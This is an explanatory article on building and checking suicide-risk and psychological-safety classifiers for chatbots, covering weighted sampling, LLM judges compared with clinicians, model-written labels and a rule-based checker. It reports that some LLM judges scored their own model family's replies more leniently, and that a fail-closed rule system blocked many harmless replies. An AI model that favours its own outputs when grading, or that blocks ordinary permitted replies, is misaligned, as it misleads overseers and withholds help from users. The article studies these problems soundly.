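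### Measuring performance on real traffic

Items that are hard for a model to classify are useful for training, but they do not represent live traffic, where most messages are easier and far fewer are risky. The usual correction for a different base rate does not solve this problem, because it assumes that safe items look the same in the training set and in live traffic. In a set of boundary pairs, the safe items were chosen because they resemble risky ones.

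A team can avoid this by giving every item a known chance of selection. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that violates a policy. An item with C views and a risk score s gets the weight

w = C × (s + ε)

where ε is a small positive number that keeps every item in the draw. The item's chance p of being picked in one draw is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. With Y = 1 for a violation and Y = 0 otherwise, the estimate is a sum over the sampled items:

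share of violating views = Σ(C × Y / p) / Σ(C / p)

Dividing by p makes an item count for more if it was unlikely to be picked, which cancels the preference for high scores.

A simplified version for the support chatbot uses two score levels and counts each message once. Suppose the classifier flags 500 of 10,000 messages, psychologists label half of the flagged messages and a tenth of the others, and the sample happens to match the true shares.

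| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |
| Messages in the sample | 250 | 950 | 1,200 |
| At risk in the sample | 40 | 2 | 42 |
| Each sampled message counts as | 2 | 10 | |
| Estimated number at risk | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Without weights, the estimated base rate is 3.5% (42 of 1,200) and the estimated recall is 95% (40 of 42). With weights, the estimates are 1% and 80%. A simple random sample of 1,200 messages would also give an unbiased base rate, but it would contain only about 12 people at risk. Its 95% interval for the base rate would be about ±0.53 percentage points, compared with ±0.31 for the weighted sample.

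The recall estimate is much less certain because it depends on two messages that count as ten each. The sample would have a 12% chance of including none of the 20 missed people, and recall would then appear to be 100%. Weighting removes the selection bias but not the uncertainty from seeing so few misses.

In Dobi and colleagues' simulation, using the risk score narrowed the interval by about 46%. Raising the score to the fourth power relied on it too heavily and made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the plain score, because the few low-scoring items in the sample then had a large effect on the estimate. Scores that had become much less accurate widened the interval by 63% but did not bias the estimate. In production, the method finds 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone.

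Pinterest has a language model label the sample and checks the model's labels against human labels. Weighting the sample does not correct wrong labels, and even a low rate of false positives can greatly inflate the estimate of how common a rare violation is.

*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate expert-labelled set that deliberately over-represents rare and difficult items. It tests whether people and models apply the policy correctly, while the daily sample measures what users see. To extend the expert set, a model predicts how likely each new item is to have come from the existing set, and unlikely items get priority. Like discriminative active learning, this method selects unfamiliar items rather than those with uncertain predictions.

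When a team has too few expert labels to estimate a classifier's performance precisely, it can add cheaper crowd-sourced labels. *Efficient Model Performance Evaluation Using a Combination of Expert and Crowd-sourced Labels* (Corbett-Davies, Nguyen and Weinsberg, 2026) presents a statistical model that Meta uses to combine the two. Its estimates are less biased than those from crowd labels alone and vary less than those from expert labels alone.

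### When the policy changes

A new policy can make old labels wrong even if every annotator applied the old one perfectly. If the chatbot's team decides that a past crisis now counts as "at risk", all the "safe" labels on messages like "I was suicidal in my twenties" become errors, concentrated in one kind of message. *Case as Judge* (2026) presents a dataset of 50,000 social media notes in which a policy change altered 10,000 labels.

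When Pinterest changes a policy, experts first relabel the reference set under the new version. Tian and colleagues then compare each item's old and new labels before anyone changes a classifier. If 30 labels in the chatbot's reference set move from "safe" to "at risk", all on messages about past crises, the new rule works as intended. But if another 15 move from "at risk" to "safe", the new wording has probably had an unintended effect. Pinterest tests its human and model labellers against the new labels only, and stores the policy version with every label so that nobody mixes old labels with new ones.

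Small training sets are quicker to relabel when a policy changes. At one minute per item, an expert could relabel the 650 items from Google's easier task in about 11 hours, while 100,000 crowd labels would take almost 1,700 hours. But Google chose those 650 items because they were close to the old boundary between the categories. A new policy moves the boundary, so the team would also need at least one new round of selection.

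*CoPE* (2025), a paper on a small model that labels content according to a written policy, describes a way to find unclear rules before training. A language model rewords the policy, and an AI system labels the same content under both versions. People review only the items whose labels differ, refine the policy and repeat the process. This finds rules that produce different labels when reworded, but not mistakes that the system makes under both versions. The small model is then trained on policies that contradict one another, so it has to read the policy to give the right label.

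*Case as Judge* avoids retraining. Its system classifies a new item by a vote among the labels of similar cases, so a team can apply a new policy by editing the library of labelled cases. The team still has to find every case that the change affects, because any outdated label will continue to count in the vote.

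## Model-written labels and expert-written rules as substitutes

In 2025 and 2026, experts usually wrote the policy for a risk classifier and labelled a small reference set, while language models labelled the training data. MindGuard's training labels came from GLM-4.6, and CRADLE Bench's came from a vote of three models. Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) likewise write in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* that clinicians usually contribute classification systems, labels and ratings to chatbot safety. In their own study, clinicians instead finalised rules that a program applies, an approach that needs no labelled training data.

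The argument for model labels is that if a model agrees with experts on a sample as well as the experts agree with each other, it can label the rest of the data far more cheaply. This assumes that the comparison is fair, that the rest of the data resembles the sample, and that the model's remaining errors do little harm to a classifier trained on its labels.

### A model judge that matches clinicians

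VERA-MH is an automated test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide, developed at the mental-health company Spring Health. A language model, the judge, rates each conversation. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), Bentley, Belli and colleagues compared the judge with six of the company's clinicians on 90 simulated conversations. One psychologist and two counsellors or family therapists independently rated each conversation on five aspects, such as whether the chatbot detected the risk and guided the user to human help. The options were "best practice", "suboptimal", "high potential for harm" and "not relevant". The judge received the same questions and instructions as the clinicians, whose majority rating became the consensus.

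| Comparison | Krippendorff's alpha | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians with each other | 0.77 | 0.71 to 0.82 |
| GPT-4o with the clinicians' consensus | 0.81 | 0.75 to 0.87 |
| GPT-4o with the psychologist | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| All raters, with GPT-4o as an extra one | 0.76 | 0.71 to 0.81 |

Agreeing with a consensus is easier than agreeing with one person, so the 0.81 does not mean that GPT-4o was better than a clinician. In the earlier example of experts who each mislabel 10% of items, two experts agree on 82% and a majority of three is right on 97.2%. A model with the same error rate would also agree with any one expert on 82% of items, but with the majority on 88% (0.9 × 0.972 + 0.1 × 0.028), because the vote removes most of the experts' errors.

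A fairer comparison sets GPT-4o's disagreement with individual clinicians against the clinicians' disagreement with each other. The clinicians disagreed with each other in 229 of 1,350 pairs of ratings, and GPT-4o disagreed with a clinician in 232 of 1,350, so on this sample the model agreed with a clinician about as often as another clinician did. The figure of 0.80 for the psychologist is effectively a comparison with the consensus, because the psychologist dissented in only 7 of the 113 two-to-one splits and so gave almost the same ratings as the consensus.

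Overall agreement was a poor guide to how many dangerous replies a judge found. The consensus gave 106 ratings of "high potential for harm". Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest alpha of the four judges tested (0.82) but found only 82 of the 106, while GPT-5.2 had an alpha of 0.78 and found 90. Choosing a labeller by alpha would have meant choosing the judge that missed the most harm, although the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

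Combining several judges might not recover these misses. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 had an alpha of 0.87 with each other, higher than either had with the consensus. If their errors were independent, they would agree less with each other than with the consensus, so they probably disagree with the clinicians on some of the same cases. Running the same judge again helps even less, since each judge's five runs agreed at 0.92 or above.

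The clinicians all worked for one company and trained together on the form, which may have raised their agreement. Bentley and colleagues designed VERA-MH to compare chatbots, so they did not test its ratings as training labels.

### When the rest of the data differs from the sample

A judge's agreement with experts can change with the kind of text. In the VERA-MH study, GPT-4o's alpha with the consensus was 0.92 on conversations in which GPT-4o was also the chatbot and 0.71 on those with Gemini 3. GPT-4o may favour its own style, but the clinicians also agreed with each other most on GPT-4o's conversations, so these may have been easier to rate. Either way, a team that checked the judge only on GPT-4o's conversations would have overestimated the quality of the judge's labels on Gemini 3's.

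A judge's precision also depends on the share of risky items, as any classifier's does. A judge that finds 80% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 2% of the others will be right in 93% of its flags when 24% of replies are harmful, about the share in the clinicians' ratings. When 1% of replies are harmful, only 29% of its flags will be right. Projects that generate synthetic conversations partly avoid this problem by making risky messages common, as MindGuard did, though synthetic messages may differ from real ones in other ways.

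### Errors that high agreement can hide

Model labels can be accurate on average and still support false conclusions. Suppose a team wants to know whether teenagers or adults send the support chatbot more risky messages. Each group sends 10,000 messages, of which 100 are risky. The model finds 90 of the risky messages in each group, but it also wrongly flags 50 safe messages from adults and 150 from teenagers, whose slang it misreads. Its accuracy is above 98% for both groups, yet it flags 140 messages from adults and 240 from teenagers.

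Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this kind of error changes a conclusion. They collected 13 million labels from 18 language models on 37 social science tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, once with human labels and once with model labels, and checked whether the statistical conclusions matched.

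Labels from the best models led to a wrong conclusion in about 31% of cases, and labels from the smallest models did so in 50%. These figures average two error rates. GPT-4o's labels showed a difference in 26% of cases where the human labels showed none, and they missed or reversed the difference in 36% of cases where the human labels showed one. High accuracy reduced the risk but did not remove it. Labels with an F1 of 0.96 still led to wrong conclusions 16% of the time in one task, and labels with an F1 of 0.93 did so 50% of the time in another.

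Baumann and colleagues also found no correlation between human agreement on a task and the risk of a wrong conclusion, so a team can't assume that model labels are safe just because its experts agree. However, the researchers had first removed items on which annotators disagreed, which weakens this evidence. Most tasks with a published alpha then had an alpha of 1, leaving too little variation in agreement to test well for a correlation. Removing the disputed items probably also made the tasks easier for the models, so the risk could be higher on unfiltered data.

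The results apply most directly to teams that use model labels to compare how common a risk is in different groups or periods. In those comparisons, 100 human labels alone produced false differences about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% when a model labeled the remaining texts. However, the small human sample missed more real differences. The study did not train classifiers, but classifiers most readily learn labeling errors that are concentrated in one kind of text.

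In *PL-Guard*, Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers for Polish. They started with 6,487 labels that people had reviewed, added translated examples from WildGuardMix, and then added a much larger set labelled by GPT-4o and Llama Guard 3. The table shows F1 for separating safe from unsafe text on 900 test items.

| Training data | HerBERT, a small Polish model | Llama Guard 3 |
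|---|---|---|
| 6,487 reviewed examples | 0.927 | 0.889 |
| Plus 8,029 translated examples | 0.931 | 0.886 |
| Plus 135,497 model-labelled examples | 0.935 | 0.938 |

The model-labelled data helped Llama Guard 3 considerably but hardly changed HerBERT's score, which was already near its best with the reviewed examples alone. On a version of the test with typing errors, HerBERT's F1 fell from 0.913 with only reviewed examples to 0.879 with all the data. Part of Llama Guard's gain may reflect tendencies it shares with the test labels, which started out as its own predictions.

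### aipsy-judge: three models corrected with one psychologist

A team can try to correct model labels before training on them. In August 2026 Keeman and Keeman released aipsy-judge, a small model that grades chatbot replies for psychological safety. They had three language models grade 3,000 replies from 20 scripted scenarios, used a psychologist's ratings to decide how much to trust each model on each scale, and trained aipsy-judge on the combined grades. It runs on a single computer, so private conversations can stay there.

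The three judges were GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, none of which is among the strongest models now. Each recorded whether a crisis was present and scored every reply from 0 to 5 on six scales, including empathy, crisis handling, advice safety and boundary safety (not encouraging dependence on the chatbot). They agreed well on whether there was a crisis (alpha = 0.80) but poorly on empathy (alpha = 0.24).

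Much of the disagreement arose because one judge consistently differed from the others. Gemini gave 9.7% of the relevant replies a failing score for crisis handling, compared with 26.7% for GPT and 30.8% for Claude. In one conversation, a user had the means of self-harm at hand, and the chatbot replied warmly but did not call for urgent help or involve a parent who was present. Gemini gave this reply 5 out of 5 for both crisis handling and empathy. Averaging the three judges' scores would carry part of that leniency into the training labels.

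Keeman and Keeman also report that Gemini favoured its own family's replies, scoring them 0.99 points higher than the other two judges did. General leniency explains much of this gap, because Gemini scored all replies 0.70 points higher than the other two judges' average. Claude may have favoured its own family too. Its scores were 0.64 points below the other judges' overall but only 0.12 below on replies from Claude, although that gap may be smaller just because good replies left less room for disagreement.

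**Correcting the grades.** The psychologist rated 173 of the replies that all three models had graded. Keeman and Keeman then chose weights for each scale by hand. For empathy, they gave GPT a weight of 0.25, Claude 0.60 and Gemini 0.15. If GPT scores a reply 4, Claude 2 and Gemini 5, the plain average is 3.67, but the weighted score is 0.25 × 4 + 0.60 × 2 + 0.15 × 5 = 2.95. On average, the models' empathy scores were 0.21 points more lenient than the psychologist's before weighting and 0.01 points more lenient after it.

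The researchers deliberately made the target stricter than the psychologist's ratings on advice and boundaries, and the psychologist acknowledged being lenient on both. For example, the psychologist tended to consider medical advice safe unless it named a specific dose. The target therefore combines model scores, the psychologist's ratings and the researchers' decisions about when not to follow those ratings.

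Weighting judges differently cannot correct an error they all share. The psychologist gave the reply in the self-harm conversation 0 for empathy, but every judge gave it at least 4. Any weighted average of the judges' scores is therefore also at least 4, so a model trained on such averages cannot learn the psychologist's view.

Only about 17% of the replies failed on any scale, so the training program repeated failures to give the model more examples of them. At first it used every failure three times. Because 92% of failures involved advice or boundaries, this doubled the apparent rate of those two problems, and the model began to give low scores on them indiscriminately. The final version repeated only the rare failures on other scales, which kept the rates for advice and boundaries realistic.

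The base model was Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters, the only one of seven open models that both followed the output format and used the low end of the scale. The table compares three rounds of fine-tuning with the target. The last three rows are intraclass correlations.

| | Before fine-tuning | Version 1 | Version 2 | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis detection, kappa | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
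| Share of failures found | 22% | 40% | 37% | 49% |
| Overall score | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Advice safety | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Boundary safety | 0.78 | not given | 0.55 | 0.735 |

Crisis detection collapsed in the first version because the model usually left out the crisis answer, which came last in its output. Moving that answer earlier raised kappa to 0.84. The new way of repeating failures was added later, so it improved the overall score but not crisis detection. Advice and boundary scores ended slightly lower than they started.

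The final kappa of 0.82 measures agreement with the target, not with psychologists. It may also overstate performance on new replies, because Keeman and Keeman calculated it on all 3,000 replies, and the roughly 2,767 training examples appear to come from that set. The target depends on one psychologist, who works for the company that made aipsy-judge and helped design the test. The psychologist rated crisis handling in only about 11 replies, so the evidence for the weights on that scale is especially weak. Keeman and Keeman acknowledge these limits and are preparing a study with several raters.

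For screening, they emphasise that the model found 92% of the crises in the target. Its ratings of how chatbots handled those crises are less certain. In the self-harm conversation, aipsy-judge detected the crisis and described the reply as too soft, but gave it 2.5 for crisis handling. Only scores below 2.5 count as failures, so this reply would narrowly pass.

### Labels that people revise after seeing a model's answer

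Many projects have people revise model labels. The main danger is anchoring, which *The LLM Effect* (2024) describes as the strong influence of an initial piece of information on later decisions. An annotator who sees "safe" next to the message about finding a home for the dog may look for reasons to agree and miss the hint.

In PL-Guard, Llama Guard proposed the labels and three annotators with professional experience in assessing AI output revised them. All three independently reviewed the first 100 items, with an alpha of 0.92, and each remaining item had a single reviewer. That alpha is hard to interpret because all three started from the same suggestions, and accepting every one without reading the text would have produced an alpha of 1. The reviewers clearly did not accept everything. If Llama Guard 3 was the version that proposed the labels, they must have rejected many, because it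 later had an F1 of only 0.84 on the finished test set and 0.46 for choosing the exact category. It is unknown how many wrong suggestions they accepted.

*PKU-SAFERLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2025) gave the model a larger role. For the paper's dataset of 265,000 questions and answers, GPT-4 proposed each label and wrote a supporting analysis. A team of 28 annotators then refined the labels, and GPT-4 inspected a fifth of the results. If it approved fewer than 80% of the sampled items in a batch, the annotators redid the whole batch. Human inspectors and researchers checked smaller samples of the batches that passed.

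This procedure can penalise annotators for correcting the model. Suppose GPT-4 is wrong on 25% of a batch, the annotators correct every error, and GPT-4 repeats its original judgments during inspection. It would approve only 75% of the items and send back a correctly labelled batch. GPT-4 used lenient criteria for inspection, which makes this less likely, but an annotator who wants to avoid extra work still has a reason to agree with it. Ji and colleagues report that the joint procedure made labels more consistent, but annotators anchoring on GPT-4's judgments would also make them more consistent.

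Neither project reports a comparison group of annotators who worked without suggestions, so it is unclear how much anchoring occurred in either. Other studies give mixed evidence. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found anchoring in crowd workers on a deliberately ambiguous task but did not establish whether domain experts would resist it better. *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) found that students corrected many wrong suggestions, but warned that annotators may accept more errors as they come to trust a model.

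A team could measure anchoring by hiding the model's suggested label on a random share of items. If experts choose the model's label on 80% of items when they can't see it and 90% when they can, the suggestion changed their answer on about one item in ten. The team would need trusted labels for some of those items to tell whether the changes were improvements. It could also add a few deliberately wrong suggestions and count how many the experts accept.

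### Classifiers that read the policy

Another way to use less expert labelling is to give the classifier the experts' rules at run time, as with OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard. *SafePyramid* (2026), a test of such classifiers, gave this model the policy as the developer's instructions and the conversation as the user's message. *PolicyGuard* (2026) uses the 20-billion-parameter version to check prompts for sensitive data before they reach a coding agent, and a company only has to change a policy file to configure it.

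This makes policies much easier to change. If the support chatbot's team decides that past crises should count as "at risk", it can edit a sentence instead of relabelling thousands of messages. The team still needs expert labels to test whether the classifier applies the new sentence correctly. OpenAI has also observed that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can perform better, which suggests that a written policy leaves out some of what examples teach.

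It is also harder to notice that a rule is unclear when no people apply it. If psychologists disagree about what counts as "present danger", their disagreement reveals the ambiguity. A single model may interpret the term the same way every time, so the team may never notice that it is ambiguous.

### Four rules from two clinical trainees

In October 2026, Lyu and colleagues described a system that applies rules more transparently. The research team drafted four rules from published guidelines, and two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology corrected and finalised them:

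- A reply must include a recognised crisis resource if the user is in crisis or the conversation concerns self-harm, apart from disordered eating.
- It must refer the user to a licensed professional if the user's problems are moderate or worse.
- It must never give a dose, or instructions for taking a medication it names.
- When the topic is self-harm or disordered eating, it must not give a numeric target or affirm the behaviour.

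For each message and reply, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters answers 16 factual questions, such as whether the user mentions lethal means. A text search replaces the model's answer to one question, whether the reply contains the US emergency numbers 988 or 911. Ordinary code then applies the rules, so the same facts always lead to the same decision. The researchers checked all 393,216 valid combinations of facts and used a program for logical proofs to confirm seven properties of the rules.

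For the message about the dog, the model still has to make the difficult judgment of whether the text contains a sign of crisis. If it outputs "no", the code may let through a reply that only congratulates the user on finding a home for the dog. If it outputs "undetermined", the system defaults to the more dangerous possibility and requires a crisis resource. Lyu and colleagues call this a fail-closed policy. The researchers chose it, and the trainees agreed to keep it after seeing its drawbacks.

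Lyu and colleagues compared the system with a judge that used the same Llama model and the same rules but decided in one step.

| | Rule system | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| False crisis alarms | 39 of 81 (48.1%) | 23 of 81 (28.4%) |
| Missed violations of the crisis rule | 2 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Asked for a crisis resource that the reply already contained | 0 of 65 | 55 of 65 |
| Blocked replies in harmless conversations | 22 of 50 | 4 of 50 |

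The judge was therefore better at avoiding false crisis alarms. Both systems missed the same number of violations, but with only 13 violations in total, this is weak evidence about safety. The judge's strangest errors were requests for resources that the replies already contained. When the researchers asked the same model whether those 55 replies contained a resource, it answered correctly for 54. This suggests that it could find the information but did not apply the rule. The rule system cannot make this error because it searches for the numbers, an advantage the judge did not have.

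The downside of caution became clearer when the researchers revised the system. They added self-injury without suicidal intent to the crisis rule, narrowed the definition of acute distress and reworded the factual questions. On the 94 messages that the trainees had labelled, the reported rates imply that false crisis signals fell from 55 to 30 of 76, while correct ones fell from 17 to 15 of 18. But the revised system blocked more replies to 500 new prompts that sound risky and that most of a panel of safety classifiers had judged harmless. The number of blocked replies rose from 30 (6.0%) to 80 (16.0%).

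Because the system records every fact and rule, Lyu and colleagues could trace this increase. Applying the new rules to the old facts changed only one of the 500 outcomes, so the rules alone were not the cause. The narrower definition led the model to leave acute distress undetermined in 56 conversations, and the fail-closed policy blocked all 56. If the system had ignored undetermined facts, it would have blocked only 24 of the 500 replies. Sending every conversation with an undetermined fact to a human reviewer would have meant 431 reviews.

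Besides the replies it blocked, the system added a referral to another 364 of the 500 and left only 56 unchanged. The researchers conclude that it is not ready for use. A similar increase in interventions by a classifier trained on labels would be much harder to explain, because the team would have no record of which facts led to each decision.

The rules also represent very few clinicians. The trainees agreed outright on 41 of the 94 reference labels, and for another 52 the researchers used the more experienced trainee's answer. That trainee also settled the four open questions about the rules. The labels record which rules matter for a message, but not the correct answers to the individual factual questions. Measuring how often Llama gets those facts wrong would require clinicians to label each fact, making up to 15 judgments for each message and reply instead of one.
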